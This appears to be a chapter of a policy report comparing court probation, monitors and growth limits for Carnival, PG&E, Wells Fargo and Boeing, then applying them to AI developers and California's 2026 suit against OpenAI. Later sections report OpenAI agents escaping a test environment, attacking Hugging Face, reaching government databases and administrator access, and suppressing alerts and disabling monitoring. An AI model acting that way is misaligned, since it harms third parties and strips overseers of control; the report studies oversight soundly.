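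The court's plan required Carnival to have an independent office, the Incident Analysis Group, to investigate what went wrong on its ships. In the first year the monitor severely criticised the company's investigations. In October 2021, with six months of probation left, the monitor and auditor found that the office still lacked independence and avoided looking for root causes. Managers had limited what investigators could examine. Departments under investigation reviewed and delayed draft reports, and in at least one case an executive who was the subject of hotline allegations was allowed to comment on the report. Some reports found "no evidence" for a complaint when there was evidence.

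An investigation that only blames a crew member may miss most of what went wrong. Holland America, one of Carnival's lines, commissioned a study of a rise in illegal discharges. According to the Miami Herald, the study traced many of them to complex rules, heavy workloads and misunderstandings in the engine room. Disciplining an engineer would not fix any of these problems. In another case, the company's engineers had warned that other rubbish was getting into food waste, but managers ignored them until the auditor looked inside the tanks.

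The Court Appointed Monitor (2022), in a closing letter to the court, describes an "anti-learning culture" of avoiding information uncomfortable to the company's leaders. In October 2021 the chairman told the judge that he did not recognise the company he heard about in court, citing a visit to a new ship, the *Mardi Gras*, where he had found relations as open as they could be. An internal investigation finished three months later found that crew members on that ship had been bagging treated sewage by hand, day and night, in a room at about 100 degrees Fahrenheit. They had once had to leave the room because of unsafe levels of hydrogen sulphide. The chairman's position was much like that of the pump maker's executive, who saw a summary with no open major faults.

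On 7 January 2022 the company admitted that it had failed to establish an independent investigations office and paid another $1 million. The office now had to report to a committee of the board, and it gained the power to open investigations and set their scope. Missing a deadline would cost $100,000 a day, rising to $500,000 after ten days.

Carnival met every deadline that fell before the monitor left in April, perhaps because of the daily penalties, but the monitor and auditor doubted that some of the changes would work. For example, Carnival had to adopt the ordinary civil standard of proof, under which a claim stands if it is more likely true than not. It put the standard in its manual but added that "verifiable facts" must support a claim, and some investigators took this to mean that statements in interviews were not enough.

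By the time Carnival's probation ended in April 2022, the company had replaced its chief legal officer, given its compliance manager more authority and added environmental officers. A survey of more than 75,000 employees in 2018 and 2019 had rated its compliance culture "Apathetic", the second lowest of five levels. A second survey in 2021 found an improvement, but the rating stayed the same. The monitor judged that the risk of similar failures had probably fallen, but declined to give a simple answer on whether Carnival had dealt with their causes.

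The case also gives reason to doubt that monitors' reports must always be secret. Ford and Hess's interviewees had argued that staff would be less frank if their words became public. The Court Appointed Monitor found that publication, which began in 2019, seemed to make employees more willing to talk, because they could see that their concerns reached the judge while their names stayed private. This is one monitor's impression, and employees had other reasons to open up as changes began.

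### PG&E: a judge presses on wildfire safety

In 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people, injuring 58 and destroying 38 homes. The company was convicted of six felonies in 2016 and began five years of probation in January 2017 (Dalton, 2022, *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate*).

The conviction was about gas, but the judge soon focused mainly on power lines. California law requires utilities to remove trees that might fall on their lines, and PG&E had fallen far behind over several decades. A tree that hits a live wire can throw sparks, or it can lean on the wire and conduct electricity into the ground for hours, heating until it catches fire. PG&E's equipment caused 17 of the fires that burned through northern California's wine country in 2017.

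Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described what followed in *Final Comments of District Court Upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (2022). He proposed making PG&E switch off lines before a windstorm if it had not cleared the dangerous trees around them. PG&E fought the proposal, partly because its customers depended on electricity. Alsup did not order the shutoffs but kept urging them, and PG&E then adopted its own shutoff programme. In 2019, despite severe windstorms, the local distribution lines that carry PG&E's power to customers started no fires. The company's photographs showed hundreds of fallen trees and branches lying on lines that had been switched off. However, one of its high-voltage transmission lines started a very large fire that year.

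After customers complained about the power cuts, PG&E relaxed its criteria so that more lines would stay on. In 2020 a tree fell on a live PG&E line during a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people and destroyed 204 buildings. PG&E had a reason besides money to limit power cuts, which can endanger people who use medical equipment at home. But the reform that seems to have worked best under probation lasted in its strict form for only a year. Alsup had urged the reform but not ordered it, so PG&E seems not to have needed his permission to weaken it, and he learned of the change only later.

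The Dixie Fire of 2021 depended on one safety decision, whether to switch off a power line. Soon after dawn on 13 July, PG&E learned that two of the three customers on a remote ten-mile line had lost power. The third, a railway, had batteries for its signals. A PG&E worker took more than five hours to reach the first site and over four more to reach the fault, where a tree was leaning on a live wire and a small fire had begun. Nobody had switched off the line. The fire became the second largest in California's history.

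PG&E had reason to think a harmless cause, such as a bird touching two wires, was more likely. Alsup replied that it should have weighed the consequences as well as the odds. Suppose one such fault in a thousand starts a fire, and a fire does $1 billion of damage. Leaving the line on has an expected cost of $1 million, while switching it off would have inconvenienced nobody. Alsup concluded that PG&E preferred to leave power on until somebody actually knew of a fire or imminent danger. While the fire was still burning, the company announced new settings that cut power faster when sensors detect a disturbance. Alsup thought these settings would have prevented the fire.

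He also blamed PG&E's use of contractors to find and remove dangerous trees. This saved on wages and let the company argue in court that it had relied on professionals. PG&E said it could not find enough professionals, and Alsup replied that it could train its own. He eventually required it to employ at least 30 inspectors, and later regretted not requiring more. Courts rarely give orders this specific, but 30 people could do little about a backlog that he thought would take at least seven more years to clear.

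When PG&E's probation ended in January 2022, Alsup wrote that he "must acknowledge failure". He counted at least 31 wildfires that PG&E had started during it, which burned almost 1.5 million acres and 23,956 structures and killed 113 people. KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'* puts the deaths at 111. PG&E blamed climate change, drought and bark beetles. Alsup agreed that these had made the fires worse but saw them as reasons to clear trees sooner.

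Some victims asked the judge to keep PG&E on probation. The nearest precedent suggested that he could not extend it beyond five years, and he would not try unless prosecutors asked. They declined, citing the case's "unique history and circumstances", according to Claims Journal's *PG&E's Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries* (2022). PG&E's probation therefore ended on schedule, even though the judge called the company a continuing menace to the state.

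### Wells Fargo: a limit on growth until repair

A limit on growth forbids a company to expand but lets it carry on its existing business. The best-known example is the limit placed on Wells Fargo by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, which supervises large banking groups. Between 2011 and 2015 Wells Fargo opened roughly 1.5 million accounts that its customers had not authorised. The WBK Firm's *The Federal Reserve Imposes Limits on a National Bank's Growth* records that the bank paid $185 million in fines in 2016. In its *Order to Cease and Desist* of 2 February 2018, the Federal Reserve found that Wells Fargo had pursued sales and growth without making sure that its managers could control the risks.

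Under the order, the bank's total assets, averaged over two quarters, could not exceed their level at the end of 2017. That was $1.95 trillion, according to Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth, cites internal governance and risk management* (2018). The bank had 60 days to submit plans for a more effective board and better control of risk. The plans had to cover three of the four influences on a safety decision:

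- pay and other incentives, including consequences for employees who broke the rules;
- the authority, staff and expertise of the risk managers, who would report separately from the business units they checked;
- the route by which serious risks would reach the board.

The fourth influence, the authority to stop work, received less attention. The order required risk managers to have "stature" and "authority", but did not specify that they could block a product.

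Before the regulator could lift the limit, it had to approve the bank's plans, and the bank had to carry them out. An outside expert acceptable to the regulator then had to review the result, and the regulator had to be satisfied with the review. A second outside review would later test whether the improvements worked and would last. The bank also had to send quarterly progress reports, and the regulator could add further restrictions if progress was too slow.

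Wells Fargo agreed to replace four directors during 2018. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* notes that the regulator also published letters reprimanding the former chief executive and a former lead director. The order set a deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first outside review, which Wells Fargo said it would meet, but the growth limit stayed in place for more than seven years. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* lifted it on 30 May 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) announced the decision on 3 June and said that it had also done its own assessment of the bank's management. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the 2018 order in March 2026, after the second review.

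A growth limit costs a company more the longer it lasts. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose Wells Fargo would otherwise have grown by 3% a year and earned a profit of 1% on its assets. After one year, the limit would have left it $58 billion smaller and cost it about $0.6 billion a year in profit. After seven years and four months, the gap would have reached about $470 billion and the lost profit about $4.7 billion a year, or 25 times the 2016 fines. This growing loss would give a bank more reason to finish a reform than a fine it had already paid.

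The limit also avoids part of the deterrence trap, because the company does not have to find cash and can keep its existing staff and customers. It still harms some outsiders, such as businesses that wanted a loan and people the bank would have hired. If a regulator is slow or demands too much, a company that has already reformed stays under the limit. The limit also puts less pressure on a company that was unlikely to grow anyway. PG&E, which supplies power to a fixed area, could have stayed the same size without clearing any more trees.

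A growth limit also doesn't stop harm at the company's present size. It suited the problem at Wells Fargo in 2018, because the bank had put sales growth ahead of control. For a single dangerous product, an order not to sell it would be more direct. The pump maker could comply with a limit on its total sales and still ship the faulty alarm.

In a statement quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr credited the repair to focused management, strong board oversight and strict supervision. The growth limit was one of several pressures. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* says the bank had once faced more than a dozen regulatory orders. The bank also had a new chief executive, Charlie Scharf, for most of the period. Any of these might have brought reform, though the growth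 limit was the restriction investors watched most closely as it neared its end.

### Boeing: a settlement agreement without a monitor

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when the software could operate. As a result, pilots' manuals and training materials did not mention the software.

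In January 2021 Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth just over $2.5 billion. Only $243.6 million of this was a fine; $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. Boeing had to strengthen its anti-fraud programme, meet prosecutors at least every quarter and report to them each year. Prosecutors did not ask for a monitor, partly because they believed the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it.

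That reasoning is close to Arlen and Kahan's, who would bring in outsiders only when managers themselves gain from weak policing. But it depended on how the prosecutors defined the problem, and they had defined it as deceiving a regulator. Boeing therefore reported to them on its controls against fraud, and they had little reason to ask how it checked work in its factories. On 5 January 2024, two days before the term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

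Four months later, prosecutors told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, carry out and enforce an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud across its operations. Boeing disagreed, but in July 2024 it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept a monitor for three years.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December. He objected that the court would have no part in choosing the monitor, that following the monitor's recommendations would not be a condition of probation, and that the plea included a clause about diversity in the monitor's selection. In May 2025 prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. It kept the extra fine and the $455 million, added $444.5 million for the families, and replaced the monitor with an outside compliance consultant hired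 by Boeing. O'Connor agreed to dismiss the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no legal power to refuse.

After the panel blew out, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, and it did not raise the cap to 42 until October 2025. The cap applied directly to the factory, and Boeing lost sales every month it stayed in place. The FAA imposed it under its own regulatory powers, separately from the criminal case.

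### Why delay suited some of the companies

The table compares the main sanction in each case and leaves out the FAA's limit on Boeing.

| | Access | Power to punish a breach | Cost of delay to the firm | Proof required for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnival | Ships, offices, documents and staff; the company resisted at first | Fines, new conditions and a threatened ban from ports | Low at first; daily penalties later | None once five years had passed |
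| PG&E | Hearings, company filings and a monitor's reports | New conditions and resentencing | Low; clearing trees and cutting power were expensive | None once five years had passed |
| Wells Fargo | Examiners, quarterly reports and outside reviews | Further restrictions | High, and rising every year | Accepted plans, reforms in practice and an outside review |
| Boeing | Meetings with prosecutors and Boeing's own reports | Prosecution on the original charge | Low until prosecutors found a breach | No finding of breach by prosecutors |

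Wide access was not enough to produce quick reform. Carnival's auditor and monitor probably saw more of the company's daily work than prosecutors saw of Boeing's, and they identified the weakness in Carnival's investigations in the first year. Carnival did not have a properly independent office until the fifth year, and it took a second guilty plea to get one.

A fixed term can make waiting profitable. If a reform costs $100 million a year and probation lasts five years, a company that delays the reform for two years saves $200 million. If the court then fines it $20 million, it is still $180 million better off, and its probation ends on the same day. A growth limit without an end date removes this advantage because the company cannot outlast it. Daily penalties have a similar effect when a court can name a task and a deadline, though a company can meet the deadline with something that does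 not work, as Carnival did with its manual.

Probation and the growth limit also put the burden of proof on different sides. The court or prosecutors had to show that Carnival had broken a condition of its probation, while Wells Fargo had to show that it had fixed its own problems, and any uncertainty counted against the bank. Putting the burden on the company is useful when outsiders know that it is failing but cannot say exactly how. It also gives the regulator great power over a company that can no longer tell what would satisfy the regulator.

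The size of the available penalty mattered too. The prosecutors overseeing Boeing could revive a criminal case against one of the country's largest manufacturers or do little, and when they found a breach they spent a year negotiating. The judge overseeing Carnival had smaller penalties that she was willing to use, but they were trivial compared with the company's revenue. Carrying out her most effective threat would have hurt thousands of crew members and port workers.

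### What four chosen cases cannot prove

This section covers these four companies because their cases became famous and left long public records. Companies that quietly reformed under a monitor attract less attention, so these cases may make probation and settlement agreements look worse than they usually are. All four companies are also very large, and a $20 million fine that Carnival could ignore would ruin most of the companies that federal courts sentence.

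Success means something different in each case. Alsup judged PG&E by fires and deaths, while the Federal Reserve judged Wells Fargo by its plans, controls and outside reviews. If Alsup had used the Federal Reserve's kind of test, he could have cited PG&E's power shutoffs, new inspectors and faster switches as signs of success. The outside reviews of Wells Fargo are confidential, so the public cannot check whether employees now make different decisions. The growth limit on Wells Fargo may have worked better than PG&E's probation, but the Federal Reserve may also have applied an easier test.

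Much of the evidence comes from the supervisors. Seitz was asking the Sentencing Commission for better tools, and a monitor has an interest in showing that monitoring helped. The companies described events differently. Carnival's final report to the court presented its environmental reforms as its own initiatives and didn't mention its probation violations, and prosecutors filed a sharp reply. PG&E and its monitor criticised each other's closing reports. The facts are fairly secure where a company pleaded guilty to a violation, but the supervisors' explanations of why it happened are less certain.

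Nobody can observe how these companies would have behaved without supervision. PG&E might have started still more fires, and Wells Fargo might have reformed under its new chief executive without a cap on its assets. The closest comparison comes from Carnival, where probation no longer covered one cruise line after it stopped calling at American ports. Seitz reports that the second culture survey found improvement in the lines still under supervision and an apparent decline in the one that had left. She calls this inconclusive, and the comparison depends on a single line, surveyed after the pandemic had halted most of its work.

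## Fines and court orders that AI developers now face

A $20 million fine made little difference to Carnival, and California's AI safety law caps fines on AI developers at $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars. But when California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in November 2026, it relied on much older laws, which allow a judge to fine the company and order it to change how it works.

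### What the new AI laws punish

Legislators have aimed the new laws mainly at developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, often called frontier models. The table compares the European law with those of California and New York. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same subject.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Enforcer | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Document the model; if it poses a "systemic risk", also test it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
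| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |

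New York's legislature had originally passed maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by nine-tenths.

SB 53 requires a developer to write its own safety framework and lets the state fine the developer for breaking it, but does not specify how safe a model must be. The fine encourages vague promises, though public criticism may discourage them. A developer that promises two weeks of testing before every release risks a fine if it stops after one week, while a promise of "appropriate testing" is much harder to break.

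The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into another company's servers and hurt nobody, the break-in would not count as loss of control under the law. It might fall under another part of the definition, which covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but many near misses would fall under neither part.

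These laws mostly affect one of the four influences on a safety decision, the flow of information. The EU law comes closest to affecting another, the authority to stop work, because the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing.

### The fines compared with the cost of a delay

A developer that earns $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. The maximum European fine for it would be $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue. Because the law bases the maximum on turnover from the previous financial year, the fine is a lighter burden on a fast-growing company. If revenue had since tripled to $60 billion, $600 million would be less than four days' revenue.

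Revenue is a rough guide to what a company can afford. A manager deciding whether to postpone a release compares the fine with the cost of the delay. That cost is usually much less than a week's total revenue, because customers go on paying for the older models. The table uses invented figures for how much a new model would add to a $20 billion revenue:

| Increase in revenue from the new model | Revenue lost in a week's delay | Delay that costs $1 million | Delay that costs $600 million |
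|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.8 million | 44 hours | 3 years |
| 10% | $38 million | 4.4 hours | 16 weeks |
| 30% | $115 million | 1.5 hours | 5 weeks |

In every row, a week's delay costs more than a single $1 million fine, even if the state is certain to find the violation. The European maximum is a much stronger deterrent. By Becker's condition, it would outweigh the cost of a week's delay in the middle row if the chance of detection were above about 6%. For a three-month delay, which would cost $500 million, the chance would have to be above 83%. The Commission is also unlikely to impose the maximum for a first or minor breach, since the law requires it to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

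These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If a rival wins a tenth of the new business in the middle row during the week and keeps it for a year, the developer loses another $200 million. But running the model costs money, so the lost profit is smaller than the lost revenue, and if rivals also hold back, the developer may lose hardly any customers. A delay can save money if it prevents an expensive failure. The people deciding on the release don't know which of these will happen, and those with a deadline have a reason to expect that waiting will lose the most money.

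Even a small fine can have an effect. At the paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied, modest fines seem to have worked by showing that the regulator was willing to act. There are few frontier developers, so all of them would hear about a first fine under SB 53. It might make them check their own safety frameworks. It might also reassure them that the state could do nothing worse, much as a fine for late pickup seems to have reassured parents at day-care centers in Haifa.

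### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes the suit as the first by a state over such attacks.

California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by testing dangerous models without enough protection and misleading the public about its precautions. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe tests could do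 more harm to companies, government bodies and people online than good to society.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had got out and were misusing other people's systems. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The office also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and continued its tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. It blames "an internal culture" that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

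According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some of these cases may have been trivial, but others were serious if the complaint is right. It says that agents got into foreign government databases holding health information and, in another case, gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

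The figure is also hard to compare across developers. A developer that watches its agents closely will record more escapes than one that does not, just as a good monitor can raise a company's recorded violations. If a rival reported five incidents, it might have safer tests or worse detection.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. This reply could help OpenAI against the charge that its culture was unusually careless. It helps less on whether the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI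 could have prepared for a problem that every major lab had identified.

The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's cooperation. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

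Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's publications. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that publishing less is safer, which is a version of Arlen's objection to fines. But the state is also suing OpenAI partly because it thinks the company has disclosed too little. The suit will encourage openness only if companies that withhold information end up worse off than those that disclose it.

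### What the court could order

California is asking for injunctions, civil penalties, the return of money gained through unfair competition, and disgorgement. Mint reports that the state wants an order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. An order worded that way would leave both sides arguing about what counts as safe. A judge could more easily enforce an order to cut a test environment off from the internet, or to have someone on duty who can shut down a test.

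Under the Unfair Competition Law, a judge may make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, and may appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes control of property or a business. This power seems broad enough to let the judge appoint a monitor too. The nuisance claim also lets the judge order OpenAI to remove the danger, which can be expensive. In 2019 three paint companies settled a long-running Californian nuisance case by agreeing to pay $305 million, mainly to deal with lead paint in homes.

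Such orders could cost OpenAI far more than a fine. If a $20 billion developer had to suspend testing until it rebuilt its test environment, and this delayed a new model by two months, it would lose more than $300 million in revenue, based on the middle row of the table. An order can also deal with the danger directly.

Disgorgement will be difficult to calculate. OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models, so the state would have to show how careless testing led to profits from products the company sold later. It could instead claim the money OpenAI saved by not paying for better isolation and more staff to watch the tests. The federal sentencing guidelines treat such savings as a gain, but a California court would not have to follow them. The savings might also be small compared with the risk. If a company could have prevented an attack by spending $5 million on monitoring, taking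 back that $5 million would give the company little reason to spend the money next time.

The suit could produce useful information even if the state loses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could reveal more about what happened. Internal messages might show who saw the warning signs and who could have stopped the tests. If the two sides settle before trial, much of this may stay secret. A judge may also reject some or all of the state's claims.

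### Why the penalty depends on how the court counts

The complaint seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. The two named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. A single violation would therefore cost them $5,000 together, so the size of the penalty depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation. Three possibilities are:

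| What counts as one violation | Number of violations | Total for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading assurance about safety | 1 million (invented) | $5 billion |

For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the first total is about ten minutes' revenue and the last is three months' revenue. Courts have used methods similar to the one behind the last total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. The trial judge had counted individual misleading communications and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each.

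The judge does not have to award the full $2,500 per violation. By law, she must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets, debts and net worth. If the total came to $5 billion, she could therefore lower the amount per violation, but if it came to $400,000, she could not raise that amount above $2,500.

The largest penalties are likely to come from the claim that OpenAI misled people, because one statement can reach millions of customers, while one careless test is perhaps a single violation. These penalties might not make testing safer, since a company can avoid misleading its customers either by testing more carefully or by promising less, which is cheaper. An injunction about testing would at least apply to the tests themselves.

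The same question could arise under SB 53, because its $1 million limit also applies to each violation. Suppose a developer's framework requires 12 tests before a release and the developer skips all of them. The state might count one violation or 12. Even a $12 million fine would be less than the cost of a week's delay in the middle row of the earlier table.

### Florida, other states and the Federal Trade Commission

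Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 over harm to people who use ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings and hiding serious risks from the public (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida is seeking an injunction, damages, disgorgement and up to $10,000 per violation.

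Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*. At $10,000 per violation, the state would have to prove 100,000 violations for every billion dollars, so the size of the penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted, as it does in California.

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. Admati and colleagues' model supports this approach unless the firm or an insurer pays on his behalf. But a chief executive may not know about a particular test, and penalising him would affect the staff who run it only if he changed their instructions or pay.

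By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Myrow reports that another 15 had demanded that it keep its records of the Hugging Face attack. Keeping them would preserve evidence for later cases.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, which could take years. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek a penalty for each breach. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. An FTC order against an AI developer might therefore carry no fine at first but expose the developer to large penalties if it later broke its promises.

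### Who would bear a large fine

A fine of several billion dollars would get the attention of any AI developer, but the people who make its safety decisions might bear very little of it. Many developers spend more than they earn and depend on investors for the difference. For a developer valued at $500 billion, the European maximum of $600 million is 0.12% of its value. Investors could replace the money by buying new shares, and might not ask the company to change how it tests its models. An employee with $5 million in shares would lose about $6,000 if the shares fell by the same proportion, which is probably less than a bonus for releasing a model on time.

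Investors could also make a sanction more effective. A company that needs new money every year has to answer investors' questions each time, and they may worry more about a court order that halts testing than about a fine, because a halt threatens the growth they are paying for. They might then insist on better safeguards before they invest, though they might also press the company to settle quickly and on narrow terms.

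California seeks penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, and the state's insurance code forbids insurers to cover fines, penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under that law. The ban does not mention public nuisance, so OpenAI and its insurers could still dispute who pays to comply with an order to remove the danger. Other states have their own rules, which may give a developer more protection.

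For now, the legal maximum limits fines more than developers' assets do. The deterrence trap hardly matters when the maximum fine is $1 million, which a large developer earns in less than half an hour. Assets would matter much more after a disaster. If an escaped agent shut down hospitals across a country and did $2 trillion of damage, a developer worth $500 billion could pay for at most a quarter of it, and would probably have lost much of its value by the time a court reached a verdict.

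## Outside assessors inside AI developers, compared with appointed monitors

California is asking a court to force changes on OpenAI, but OpenAI has already voluntarily given several outside groups access to the company. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator whom an AI developer chooses to admit under a contract that sets the evaluator's access. Assessors do some of a monitor's work, but no judge or prosecutor appoints them, and a developer can refuse a request for access without violating a court order.

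### Undertakings, pledges and the White House Accord

OpenAI accepted some oversight in October 2025, when it reorganised its business under the control of the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have powers over charities, could have challenged the plan in court. They let it go ahead after OpenAI made commitments on safety and governance, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, listed in a statement of no objection. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may observe the company's board but not sit on it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

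These undertakings give a named group the authority to stop work, which few of the sanctions in earlier sections did. But a committee with the same authority at the pump maker would have approved the update if it had seen only the summary, which listed no open major faults. It would have needed information from someone other than the managers who wanted to ship the update, and an embedded assessor could provide that.

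The pledges to admit assessors came after the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic promised independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" on 12 September 2026. Later that month OpenAI published four areas that it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle was that developers should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. That is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a manager ignored a warning.

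On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It also seems to require less than Altman promised. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which a short review of a single control might satisfy.

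Anthropic has since put limits on its own work. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that the company had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a new model, until at least January 2027. The company had also introduced a 14-day wait before newly trained frontier models can be used for research. Anthropic can reverse both decisions. An assessor with access to its records could easily check the waiting period, because it has a set length and a start date.

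### The visits of July and August 2026

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely in June. METR could read the model's raw reasoning, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, a September essay by Apollo Research (2026), argues that tests of this kind could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive or work against the people in charge of them, adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to an alarm.

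METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, tried working on site that summer in two projects. In one, two METR researchers and one from Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The article is critical, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

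According to METR's report on the attack, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. If all three researchers had spent eight hours a day reading for all six days, they would have had about seven seconds for each item and no time to interview anyone. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described in their report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

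Any monitor at an AI developer would face this problem, because the agents under investigation produce text faster than people can read it. People can check the AI readers by rereading a random sample. Suppose the AI readers dismiss 70,000 messages as harmless, and researchers reread 300 of them and find no mistakes. The researchers can then be about 95% confident that the AI readers were wrong about fewer than 1% of the messages. But that could still be almost 700 messages, and the chance that the sample includes any particular one is only 0.4%. A sample can show whether a problem is common, but it will probably miss a single message in which somebody raised the alarm. A monitor needs to talk to staff who know where to look for that message.

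The other project tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

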